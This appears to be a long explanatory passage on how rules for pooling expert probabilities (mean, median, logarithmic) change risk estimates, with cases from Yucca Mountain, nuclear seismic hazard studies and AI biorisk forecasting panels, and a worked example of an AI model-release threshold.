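Averaging distributions means averaging, at each possible frequency, the probabilities the experts give to the true value being lower. This is the linear pool applied to every possible cut-off. The mean of the pooled distribution is always the average of the experts' means. The study's published 15 is the table's 14.6, rounded.

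NRC gives the median of the pooled distribution, which differs from the median pool that takes the middle expert, as 9, just under the limit. A rough check that fits a log-normal distribution for each expert to the published interval gives a pooled median of about 7, also under the limit. The same ten opinions, pooled in the same way, put the volcano's probability above the limit if the mean is used and below it if the median is used. EPA states the limit as a yearly probability and doesn't mention either statistic in the criterion. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power companies' research body, used the mean and observed that it "fell just above" the limit.

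That split may have disappeared after the Department of Energy changed the size of the repository. The mean rose from 15 to 17, and the interval became 0.74 to 55. If the median rose in the same proportion, it would be about 10.2, which is indistinguishable from the limit.

The other common way to combine distributions is to average their *quantiles*. The organisers average the experts' 5th percentiles, then their 10th percentiles, and so on. Suppose one expert is sure that the frequency is 1 and another is sure that it is 99. Averaging their distributions gives a 50% chance of each value, whereas averaging their quantiles gives certainty that the frequency is 50, which both experts rule out.

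| Method | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the distributions (the study's method) | 0.54 | 49 | 91 |
| Average the quantiles | 2.3 | 39 | 17 |
| Geometric mean of the quantiles | 1.2 | 30 | 25 |

Averaging the quantiles wouldn't have changed the pooled mean, which is 14.6 under either of the first two methods. It would have made the experts look collectively much surer than they were, because it averages the widths of their intervals and discards the distance between them. The spread, or variance, of an averaged distribution has two parts:

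$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2,$$

where $m_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of expert $i$'s distribution, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of the means. The first part is what each expert is unsure about, and the second is how far the experts disagree. Coppersmith and Perman found that disagreement made up about a third of the total. The ten means put the second part at 99, so the total is about 300 and the standard deviation about 17, which is larger than the mean itself.

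As with single probabilities, the wider interval is right if the experts hold rival theories, and the narrower one is more reasonable if their estimates differ only because of random error. Duffield and Thompson seem to have had different theories.

### Would another panel have agreed?

Coppersmith and Perman pooled every possible subset of the ten experts to test how much the result depended on which experts were included. The mean and the 95th percentile changed relatively little once a subset had more than five members. The 5th percentile changed more, because low estimates depended on finer details of each model, such as where an expert drew the boundary of a volcanic zone.

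They also simulated 1,000 new panels by drawing ten names at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and the results were again stable. They concluded that repeating the study wouldn't produce a significantly different answer. Resampling can show how much the result depended on chance in choosing the experts, but it can't reveal a mistake that all ten made or represent a school of thought that the organisers didn't invite.

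A second elicitation came closer to a real test. An aerial magnetic survey in 1999 had suggested that there were more buried volcanoes nearby than the first panel had assumed, and the new elicitation began in 2004. According to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability* (2008), drilling and dating then showed that most of the buried rock was more than five million years old. The youngest buried group, 20 to 25 kilometres south of the site, was about 3.9 million years old.

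Although the new data removed much of the original worry, the pooled distribution grew wider. Its 5th and 95th percentiles were about 0.6 and 100, compared with 0.74 and 55 in the first study after adjustment for the new design. The experts were now considering a broader range of theories and more complicated volcanic events. The mean was slightly higher than 17 and the median slightly lower than before, so the gap between them grew. The mean is therefore above the limit and the median probably just below it.

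### The median of a million-year forecast

EPA faced a similar choice over the radiation dose to people living near the site. The Department of Energy forecasts this dose by running a computer model many times with different inputs, which produces a distribution of doses. EPA had to choose which number from that distribution to compare with the legal limit.

The 2001 standards limited the arithmetic mean of the model's doses to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years. In 2004 a federal court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off because the National Academy of Sciences, whose advice EPA had to follow by law, had not recommended it. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2005) proposed keeping the 10,000-year test and adding a second, which limited the model's *median* dose to 350 millirem a year for the period up to a million years.

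EPA objected that a few extreme runs could determine the mean. In some of the department's forecasts, where a volcano or a drilling accident struck early, the mean dose was higher than the 95th percentile. If the doses were log-normal, the central 90% would have to span a factor of about 50,000 for this to happen. It can happen more simply if a few runs give much higher doses than the rest. If 97 runs in 100 give 0.1 millirem and three give 1,000, the mean is about 30 millirem and the 95th percentile is 0.1.

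The agency also considered the geometric mean, which suits quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude, but rejected it partly because, like the logarithmic pool, it can't handle zeros. A computer will also carry forward a dose of $10^{-20}$ millirem, which is physically meaningless but greatly lowers the geometric mean. If ten runs in a hundred gave that dose and the other ninety gave 1 millirem, the geometric mean would be 0.01 millirem. The site can't produce doses large enough to offset such tiny values.

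The median has neither problem, and it equals the arithmetic mean if the doses follow a bell curve and the geometric mean if they are log-normal. But it has a worse fault for judging rare disasters, which is that it barely reflects how severe they would be. At the panel's pooled rate of 15 in a billion a year, magma has about a 1.5% chance of reaching the waste within a million years. If each run of the model represents one possible future, about 98% of runs contain no such event, so the median dose is almost the same whether the volcano would kill nobody or thousands.

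Another of EPA's reasons was that unsure modellers tend to choose pessimistic assumptions, which inflate the mean. An international review had already warned that the department's "mean" mixed cautious assumptions with statistics and so wasn't a true mean. But a pessimistic assumption built into every run raises the median too. The remedy is to make the assumptions realistic, because changing the statistic only hides part of the problem.

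The final 2008 rule dropped the median and uses the arithmetic mean throughout, with a limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 after that. The switch to the mean and the lower limit both made the long-term test stricter. If doses are log-normal and their central 90% spans a factor of 100, the proposed median limit of 350 millirem corresponds to a mean of about 930, so the final limit would be roughly nine times as strict.

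EPA gave a mainly legal reason for choosing the mean. Commenters had pointed to a recommendation in the Academy's report that "the mean values of calculations be the basis for comparison" with the standards. Three years earlier, EPA had written that the Academy did not explicitly address any particular measure. The agency never withdrew its statistical criticisms of the mean. Its 1999 proposal had also offered the option of using the higher of the mean and the median, which would have protected the public against the median's insensitivity to rare disasters.

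This dispute was about pooling simulation runs rather than experts. The share of runs that give a high dose follows from the modellers' input probabilities, so it has a definite meaning if those inputs are right, whereas the share of experts who give a high answer depends on whom the organisers invited. An average over runs is therefore easier to defend than an average over experts, but EPA still found it hard to accept when a handful of runs supplied most of the total.

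### The earthquake that one expert expected

Experts did cause the trouble in the earthquake studies. In the 1980s Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (for the NRC) and EPRI (for the power companies) each estimated the hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States, where large earthquakes are rare and records are short. Each published *hazard curves* in 1989, which show how often per year a site will shake harder than any given level. At many sites Livermore's mean hazard was far higher than EPRI's, although the medians were much closer.

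Livermore and EPRI organised their experts differently. Livermore questioned individuals, eleven about where and how often earthquakes occur and five about how strongly the ground shakes at a distance. It then combined every view on earthquake occurrence with every view on shaking. EPRI used six teams of earth scientists, each of which had to agree on a joint interpretation, and a small set of models for the shaking. Team discussion tends to filter out unusual opinions before any calculation, whereas Livermore's method kept them in the final result.

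One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts expected much stronger shaking than the other four, and that expert's estimates dominated the mean at many sites. If the other four agreed on a frequency, each pooling method would give the multiple of it shown in the table.

| Fifth expert's figure, relative to the other four | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median pool | Fifth expert's share of the linear pool |
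|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 71% |
| 50 times | 10.8 | 2.2 | 1 | 93% |
| 100 times | 20.8 | 2.5 | 1 | 96% |

Leaving that expert out brought the two studies' results much closer together. Livermore later questioned its experts again with better methods, and the revised estimates, which the NRC published in 1994, were considerably lower. Questioning the experts again was more informative than switching to a median, because it dealt with what they believed and why.

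### Median in 1997, mean in 2007

The NRC still had to tell companies how strong an earthquake a new plant should withstand, and its Regulatory Guide 1.165, issued in 1997, used the median hazard to do so. According to the median curve, the shaking a plant was designed for could have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being exceeded each year. The NRC chose that figure because it was the median chance, across a group of relatively modern plants, of shaking stronger than the plant's design covered.

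The median was a sensible choice for that purpose. The guide accepted both the Livermore and the EPRI studies, and their medians roughly agreed, so a company couldn't gain much by picking one over the other. The figure also served mainly to rank a new site against existing ones, and that ranking could hold even if the medians were too low, as long as they were too low by about the same amount at every site.

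Regulatory Guide 1.208, issued in 2007, replaced the comparison with an absolute target. It aims for a yearly frequency of about 1 in 100,000 that an earthquake will begin to damage the plant's structures permanently, and it uses the mean hazard. To calculate how often damage will occur, an engineer combines the hazard curve $H(a)$, the yearly frequency of shaking stronger than $a$, with the probability $P(a)$ that shaking of strength $a$ causes the damage:

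$$F = \int H(a)\,\frac{dP}{da}\,da.$$

The formula only multiplies $H$ by known quantities and adds the results, so averaging the experts' hazard curves first gives the same result as calculating a damage frequency for each expert and averaging those. Taking medians need not give the same result in both cases, for the same reason that the medians for separate causes of a catastrophe need not add up to the median for the total. Once the NRC wanted an estimate of risk and not just a ranking, the mean was much easier to justify. It was also consistent with the Commission's general safety goals of 1986, which use mean estimates.

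### What the seismologists argued

Seismologists were having the same argument at the time. In a 2005 exchange in *Earthquake Spectra*, Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro argued for using the mean. Someone deciding how strongly to build needs one probability for each level of shaking, and if the weights on the experts' models express degrees of belief, that probability is the weighted average. The median discards information about how much greater the hazard would be if one of the more alarming models were right.

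Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer objected that the weights shouldn't be trusted this much. An expert who gives a model a 5% weight often means only that the model is poor but shouldn't be ignored. Yet for very rare shaking, that model may supply most of the mean, so a plant's design can depend on whether the expert wrote 5% or 1%. The mean also rises to higher percentiles of the experts' distribution as the shaking becomes rarer, so two plants designed to the "mean" may have quite different safety margins. Abrahamson and Bommer preferred that regulators openly choose a percentile, either the median or a more cautious one.

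Their criticism of the weights is convincing, but a percentile depends on the same weights. It is less sensitive to a small weight on an extreme model because it ignores how extreme the model is, which is often what matters most for a nuclear plant. Explicitly choosing, say, the 85th percentile would at least show the public how cautious the regulator meant to be, but it would not give a probability that engineers could use in the damage calculation.

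## Which rule have panels on AI risk used, and would another have changed the result?

Panels on AI risk have usually reported the median, while quantitative risk models have mixed the experts' whole distributions, which is linear pooling. In the biological-risk panel with the most informative published spread of estimates, a linear pool would have given a higher risk than the median, and a logarithmic pool would probably have given a lower one. Existing thresholds for AI mostly concern a model's capabilities or the size of a disaster, so there have been hardly any numerical limits that a pooled probability could cross.

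### What a median of 0.3% leaves open

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, first as things stood and then under thirteen assumptions about language models' capabilities and several about safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these medians for the specialists.

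| Assumption | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, so 1.5% was arguably a better estimate than 0.3% by the time the study came out.

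The summary gives no reason for using the median. Its charts add a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval shows how much the median might have changed if the institute had recruited other experts, but it is easy to misread as the range of disagreement among these experts. For 46 answers, a standard interval runs from about the 16th lowest to the 16th highest, so the 15 answers at each end could lie any distance outside it.

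We therefore can't calculate the linear or logarithmic pools from these medians. If 46 experts have a median of 0.3%, their linear pool could be anywhere from about 0.16% to 48%. Their logarithmic pool could be zero if one of them answered zero.

The difference between two medians also doesn't show how much risk the typical expert attributes to AI. Suppose three experts raise their estimates from 0.1% to 1%, from 0.2% to 0.3% and from 0.9% to 1%. The median rises by 0.8 percentage points, from 0.2% to 1%, although two of the three think AI adds only 0.1 points. A linear pool avoids this problem, because the difference between two averages is the average of the differences. The specialists' median rose by 1.2 points, but the median of their individual increases could be larger or smaller.

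### A panel with a 200-fold spread

The Forecasting Research Institute published more about the spread of opinion in its follow-up on the laboratory trial. It asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%. The 25th percentile was 0.005% and the 75th was 1%, so the middle half of the forecasts spanned a factor of 200.

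These three figures show that the linear pool was higher than the median. About a quarter of the panel answered 1% or more, and another quarter answered between 0.3% and 1%. Even if everyone gave the lowest answer consistent with the published figures, the mean would be about 0.33%, and any higher answers would raise it.

An actual estimate requires a guess about the answers in the lowest and highest quarters of the panel. The log-normal formula can't be used here because, with these quartiles, it would put the linear pool above 100%. The next table instead assigns one typical answer to each quarter. For the two middle quarters, these are 0.04% and 0.55%, the geometric midpoints of the published figures on either side. The answers for the lowest and highest quarters are invented.

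| Lowest quarter says | Highest quarter says | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.10% | 0.3% |
| 0.001% | 3% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.3% |
| 0.0001% | 10% | 2.6% | 0.07% | 0.3% |

The logarithmic pool is below the median in every row, whereas in the five-expert panel it was nearly three times the median. It is lower here because the low answers are proportionally much further from the median than the high ones. The 25th percentile is one-sixtieth of the median, while the 75th is only about three times the median. A few answers in the top quarter could still raise the logarithmic pool, but only if they were extreme. An organiser who switched from the median to the logarithmic pool to take more account of high estimates would probably have got a lower number.

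The choice of pooling rule could change the pooled estimate more than a dramatic experimental result would. In the table, the linear pool is at least four times the logarithmic pool, and in the middle row it is ten times as high. By comparison, the panel's median risk rose about fourfold, from 0.3% to 1.3%, when forecasters imagined that 50% rather than 5% of the novices in a future trial would succeed at the laboratory tasks.

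The pooling rule could also matter more than the choice of forecasters. The 15 people who had best predicted the actual trial had a median of 0.18%, with quartiles of 0.01% and 0.725%. Restricting the panel to them would have lowered the median by 40%, but the panel would still have disagreed widely.

### How the forecasters revised

In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Among those with access to language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the language-model group and 12% of the internet-only group to complete them.

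Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The fall in the median mostly reflects revisions near the middle of the panel. One person's revision from 0.005% to 0.0005% would not have moved it, but would have lowered a logarithmic pool of 65 people by about 3.5%. The median would also have stayed the same if someone had gone from 20% to 10%, but the linear pool would have fallen by 0.15 percentage points, half the original median. Calculating how much the trial changed either pool would require the individual revisions.

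The middle half of the answers also spanned a much narrower range in the second survey. This should have brought the three pools closer together, unless the outermost answers did not move. The institute suggests that both the trial result and seeing each other's forecasts contributed, but only the trial result is new evidence about biology. When forecasters move towards their colleagues' answers, the choice of rule may matter less without the pooled answer becoming more accurate.

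### Eleven reviewers and their percentiles

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research institute GovAI, covers a narrower event, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. Righetti multiplied estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would try and how often an attack would spread. Righetti then compared today's risk with the risk if AI could coach 10% more science graduates through synthesising a virus like influenza and also help attackers plan.

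Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and gave their own 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Righetti looked for experts with different views and paid them $1,000 each for about five hours' work. The reviewers saw Righetti's figures first, so the close agreement between their medians and Righetti's is weaker support than if they had estimated independently.

Righetti pooled the reviews by taking the median of the reviewers' 5th percentiles, then doing the same for the 50th and 95th. Like averaging quantiles, this can hide disagreement. Suppose three reviewers give 90% ranges of 0.001% to 0.01%, 0.05% to 0.5%, and 1% to 10%. The pooled range is the middle reviewer's, 0.05% to 0.5%, which overlaps neither of the other two. If the three distributions are log-normal, a linear pool has a 90% range of about 0.0015% to 6.5%. The actual reviewers' ranges also didn't overlap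 for several of the model's inputs, which Righetti reports and shows in charts.

The result depends on which number is taken from each person, as well as on how those numbers are combined. Each person's 50th percentile is the median of their own distribution over the yearly risk. As with the volcano experts, the probability they should give for the event is the mean of that distribution, which is higher than the median when the upper tail is long. The means in the table are estimates that assume the published ranges are log-normal.

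| Estimate | Median today | Median with AI coaching | Approximate mean today | Approximate mean with AI coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 0.35% | 2.6% |
| Reviewers, pooled | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.27% | 1.1% |

Using the mean raises Righetti's own estimate of the increase due to AI from 0.9 to about 2.3 percentage points, before any pooling with other people's estimates.

The difference is larger for deaths. Righetti's central estimate, again a median, is an increase from 2,000 expected deaths a year to 14,000, which the report values at about $100 billion. On the same log-normal assumption, the means are roughly 8,000 and 58,000, and the increase is valued at over $400 billion. Righetti compares the result with OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The increase in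 deaths meets that definition whether the median or the mean is used. In dollars, the median is at the very bottom of the range and the mean is well inside it.

### Counting groups or counting people

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also reported medians, and two of its groups disagreed by nearly a factor of a hundred about the chance that a natural or engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100. Seven experts on biological risk put it at 1.01%, and 77 superforecasters put it at 0.012%, according to Bridget Williams, writing with the institute that ran the tournament.

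The organisers reported the groups separately. Anyone who wants one number has to decide whether to weight groups or people equally. The table shows both, with each person assigned their group's figure.

| Weighting | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group equally | 0.51% | 0.11% | 0.51% |
| Each person equally | 0.10% | 0.017% | 0.012% |

Switching between equal weight for each person and equal weight for each group changes the linear pool by a factor of five and the median by a factor of more than forty. If each person has equal weight, the result depends on the group sizes, which reflect recruitment and who finished the survey, not how many people in the world hold each view. Equal weight for each group gives one biological-risk expert as much influence as eleven superforecasters. Recruitment may also have affected the experts' figure, since some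 of them came from organisations that work on existential risk. The organisers thought the experts were probably more worried than typical attendees of a conference on global health security.

Each group's figure is also the sum of two medians, one for engineered pathogens and one for other pathogens, which may not equal the median of the members' own totals. The two groups gave fairly similar estimates for specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and bioweapons, even though their totals were far apart. Williams suggests that some forecasters may not have checked their totals against their answers about the parts, or that the experts were thinking of a route nobody had asked about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. It would be better to ask the forecasters which it was than to look for a formula that reconciles their estimates.

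### Models that mix whole distributions

Risk modellers have mostly taken a different approach. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models, each covering one kind of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. Experts estimate how these factors would change if AI could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty.

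A computer then draws a value for every factor from one expert's distributions, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, and repeats this many times for each expert. Combining the results gives a mixture of the experts' distributions, which is an equal-weight linear pool if every expert supplies the same number of draws.

These models multiply each expert's answers together and then pool the products, which avoids the mistake of averaging the experts' answers for each step of an attack and then multiplying the averages.

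*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the kind of claim that risk models should support, for example 90% confidence that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion once a model reaches a certain benchmark score. A linear pool makes that confidence hard to reach. If one of five experts is sure that the damage would stay below $1 billion, the pooled confidence can't go above 80%, however certain the other four are. Averaging the experts' quantiles could give 90% or more from the same opinions. A regulator who accepts such claims needs to know which pooling method produced them.

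*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a cybersecurity model that isn't specific to AI, states its choice explicitly. Each expert gives a median and a 90th percentile for how well a security control works. The modellers form two linear pools, one with equal weights and one weighted by self-rated expertise. They calculate the mean and median of each pool and use the lowest of the four values, which is the cautious choice because the quantity is the effectiveness of a defence. Like EPA's option of using the higher of the mean and the median, this protects against choosing the more reassuring statistic, but the result is no longer anyone's best estimate.

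### Combining models as well as experts

The field has no agreed method for pooling expert probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which describes finding a principled way to combine experimental, historical and expert evidence as an open problem. They expect analysts to need several models of the same risk, and think averaging the results may be the most defensible approach.

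Their example, *Bayesian model averaging*, is a linear pool of models' predictions that gives more weight to better-performing models. Weather forecasters use it and can set the weights from thousands of past days, but for an unprecedented catastrophe the weights would have to come from judgement.

Jackson and colleagues also note that two models can give different estimates of the size of a risk and still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. A panel that only has to rank safeguards may therefore not need to choose a pooling rule if its members rank them in the same order.

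Averaging is only appropriate for rival models of the same thing. Models of different attacks cover different parts of the total, so their expected losses should be added. Participants at the workshop warned that existing models cover only selected scenarios and so may give lower bounds on the total risk. No pooling rule can correct for a scenario that every model leaves out. Jackson and colleagues say that modellers may instead need upper bounds and conservative assumptions when setting or enforcing thresholds. A median of best guesses doesn't provide these.

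They are similarly cautious about replacing scarce human experts with language models, because the systems being assessed, or closely related ones, would be supplying the risk estimates. The models' answers also depend heavily on their training data. A hundred simulated experts could agree closely because they make the same errors, and all three pools would reproduce those errors.

### Limits without a probability

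Developers' safety frameworks mainly set thresholds for what a model can do and, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set none for the risk itself. Jackson and colleagues describe existing definitions as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and give "meaningful uplift" as an example of a phrase too vague to enforce consistently.

Some definitions do contain numbers, but only for the size of a disaster. California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, concerns risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm also uses size. An epidemic that kills two million people exceeds both thresholds, whether its yearly probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. Righetti compared OpenAI's definition with expected deaths per year, which combine size and probability, so the comparison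 relied on an interpretation that isn't in the definition.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. It doesn't define the term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods qualify. None of the AI rules they describe sets a maximum yearly probability of catastrophe, so none specifies whether to compare a mean, a median or a cautious percentile with such a limit.

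For example, US aviation rules require failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. But engineers can estimate the rate of such failures from component tests and long experience with similar aircraft, while an estimate of the risk of an AI-enabled epidemic depends much more on whose opinion is counted.

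Some researchers have proposed broad bands of likelihood instead of exact probabilities, with levels spanning orders of magnitude. This reduces false precision, but the choice of pooling rule could still matter. With tenfold bands, the 0.9% and 0.09% in the laboratory panel's middle row would fall into different bands, even though both come from the same hypothetical answers.

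## Can the choice of rule alone push an AI risk estimate over an action threshold?

Yes, if the threshold lies between the estimates that the different rules produce. Those estimates are far apart when experts differ by a factor of a hundred. Developers and regulators have published almost no limits on the probability of a catastrophe, so the threshold here is invented, as is the panel. In this example, the developer must withhold its model if it adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk.

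| Rule | Pool without the model | Pool with the model | Uplift, in percentage points | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.074% | 0.524% | 0.45 | Yes |
| Logarithmic | 0.044% | 0.139% | 0.095 | No |
| Median, pooling each risk and then subtracting | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.01 | No |
| Median of the experts' own uplifts | | | 0.03 | No |

The linear pool is 4.5 times the threshold, and the logarithmic pool is 5% below it. All the methods in the table lead to the same decision only if the threshold is below 0.01 or at least 0.45, so the choice of rule matters across a 45-fold range of thresholds. If the central 90% of a large panel's estimates spanned only a factor of ten, the linear pool would be about 1.3 times the logarithmic pool or the median, and a threshold would seldom fall between the linear pool and either of them.

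### Two medians for one uplift

Experts A to E estimate uplifts of 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points, so the median uplift is C's 0.03. If the organisers instead take the median of each risk first, they get 0.04% without the model (B's estimate) and 0.05% with it (B's and C's estimate), an uplift of only 0.01 points.

The linear pool can't produce this conflict. If expert $i$ gives a probability $p_i$ without the model and $q_i$ with it, then

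$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (q_i - p_i),$$

so subtracting before or after pooling makes no difference. The logarithmic pool has the same property for ratios of odds, because it averages log-odds and the difference between two log-odds is the logarithm of their ratio. The median has neither property.

| Rule | Uplift in points: pool, then compare | Uplift in points: compare, then pool | Ratio of odds: pool, then compare | Ratio of odds: compare, then pool |
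|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.45 | 0.45 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Logarithmic | 0.095 | 0.074 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

For the logarithmic rule, the 0.074 is the geometric mean of the five uplifts. If even one expert thinks the model makes no difference, that mean is zero whatever the others think. It has no sensible value if an expert thinks the model *reduces* the risk, perhaps by helping defenders more than attackers, whereas a linear pool can still average in the negative number.

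The threshold's unit therefore matters as well as the pooling rule. If the limit were a tripling of the odds instead of a rise of 0.1 points, the logarithmic pool would cross it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that limits on added risk should be absolute, because the same percentage rise means far more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. Their argument is convincing and favours a rule that treats absolute differences in probability consistently.

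Comparing the median of the experts' uplifts with a threshold amounts to a majority vote. With an odd number of experts, the median is over 0.1 exactly when more than half of them put the uplift over 0.1. Here the vote is three to two against holding the model back, and E's estimate counts as only one vote even though it is 18 times the threshold.

### Agreeing on a baseline

The median's two results are the same if every expert starts from the same risk without the model, because subtracting the same number from every estimate doesn't change their order. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* takes roughly this approach. The modellers use historical data to estimate the risk without language models, and specialists review that estimate. Other experts then estimate how each part of the risk would change if a model could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

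Experts don't always use the baseline they receive. In the ransomware study in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, one expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave an estimate with AI that was a third of it. If E made the same mistake and gave a third of 0.2% instead of 2%, the linear uplift would fall from 0.45 to 0.06 points and the model would pass. Organisers can catch this by asking anyone whose estimate with the model is below the baseline whether they meant it to be.

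The baseline also needs a definition. Koessler and colleagues point out that it could include or exclude existing AI systems, and that those systems could be the developer's own or only its competitors'. Suppose a developer releases three models in a row, and each raises the risk by 0.08 points over the previous one. None of them crosses the threshold, but together they add 0.24 points. Measuring every model against a world without any of them would capture the full increase, although that world becomes harder to imagine each year.

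### One expert more or fewer

The next table shows results for panels with different members. Where the two medians differ, it gives the difference between the pooled risks first, then the median of the experts' uplifts.

| Panel | Linear uplift | Logarithmic uplift | Median uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.45 | 0.095 | 0.01 or 0.03 |
| Without E | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Without D and E | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.03 or 0.01 |
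| With a second expert like E | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.21 or 0.22 |

Dropping E cuts the linear pool by three quarters, but the model still crosses the threshold because D alone contributes 0.1 points to a panel of four. So E alone doesn't decide the result here, though a single expert could. On a panel of $n$, one expert can put the linear pool over the threshold if their own uplift is more than $n$ times the threshold and no colleague thinks the model reduces the risk. For five experts and a threshold of 0.1 points, that takes an uplift of more than 0.5 points.

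Adding a second expert like E has the opposite effect, so that all three pools cross the threshold. The median rises by a factor of seven or more because the experts are now split evenly, with three on each side of the threshold. A developer and a critic who appear to disagree about pooling rules might therefore actually disagree about whether to invite one expert.

The logarithmic pool is so close to the threshold that a much smaller change would push it over. If A said 0.025% with the model instead of 0.02%, the logarithmic uplift would rise to 0.101 points. The developer would then have to hold the model back, even though A would put the model's own contribution at 0.015 points, far below the threshold.

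### Where a threshold comes from

Which of these numbers should the developer use? That depends on what the threshold is for, and the simplest purpose is to avoid more damage than the precaution costs. Suppose that holding the model back for a year costs $C$ and removes an added probability $u$ of a catastrophe that would do damage $H$. Holding it back is worthwhile if $uH$ is greater than $C$, so the threshold is

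$$u^* = \frac{C}{H}.$$

If a year's delay costs $1 billion and the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, the threshold is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. If people could get half the dangerous help elsewhere, the delay would remove only half the added risk, and the threshold would double.

Doctors have used this kind of reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) uses the benefits and risks of a treatment to derive how probable a disease must be before a patient should be treated. For AI, both $C$ and $H$ are much harder to estimate. Koessler and colleagues find that few regulators in any industry have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis, and that most seem to have copied limits from elsewhere. They add that many of AI's benefits, such as scientific advances, may not show up in a company's revenue. If the true cost of delay were $5 billion,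 the threshold would be 0.5 points and none of the pools would cross it.

A threshold on probability alone treats every catastrophe as equally bad. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) prefer a limit on expected harm for misuse of AI. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, subtract the same product for a world without AI, and add up the differences across all kinds of attack. Linear pooling preserves these differences and sums, provided each expert's factors are multiplied together before averaging across experts. They work through an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks but find the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support a numerical limit. A panel like the invented one would be trying to supply that missing evidence.

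### Expected loss and the linear pool

Suppose exactly one of the five experts is right and the developer has no idea which. The table applies the costs above to each possibility.

| If this expert is right | Expected damage avoided by a year's delay | Net gain from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.1 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| B | $0.1 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| C | $0.3 billion | −$0.7 billion |
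| D | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| E | $18 billion | $17 billion |
| Average | $4.5 billion | $3.5 billion |

The delay is a waste of money in three cases out of five, but it wastes less than $1 billion each time, and it saves far more in the other two. With a weight $w_i$ for each expert and $u_i$ for that expert's uplift, the expected damage avoided is

$$\sum_i w_i u_i H = H \sum_i w_i u_i,$$

which is the damage multiplied by the linear pool of the uplifts. The pool can stand in for the whole panel because damage rises in proportion to probability. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* makes the general point that the choice of pool should depend on how we measure the loss from a bad forecast.

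In an example from Toby Ord, you can have 10 for certain or take a gamble that pays 500, with a probability of winning that one expert puts at 10% and another at 0.1%. The linear pool is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, so it is better than the certain 10. The logarithmic pool is 1.04%, which makes it worth only about 5, so it is worse. If the second expert instead says one in a billion and the prize grows to 500,000, the gamble is worth 25,000 under the linear pool but still only about 5 under the logarithmic pool. Ord thinks the latter result is crazy when one of the two experts gives a 10% chance of winning.

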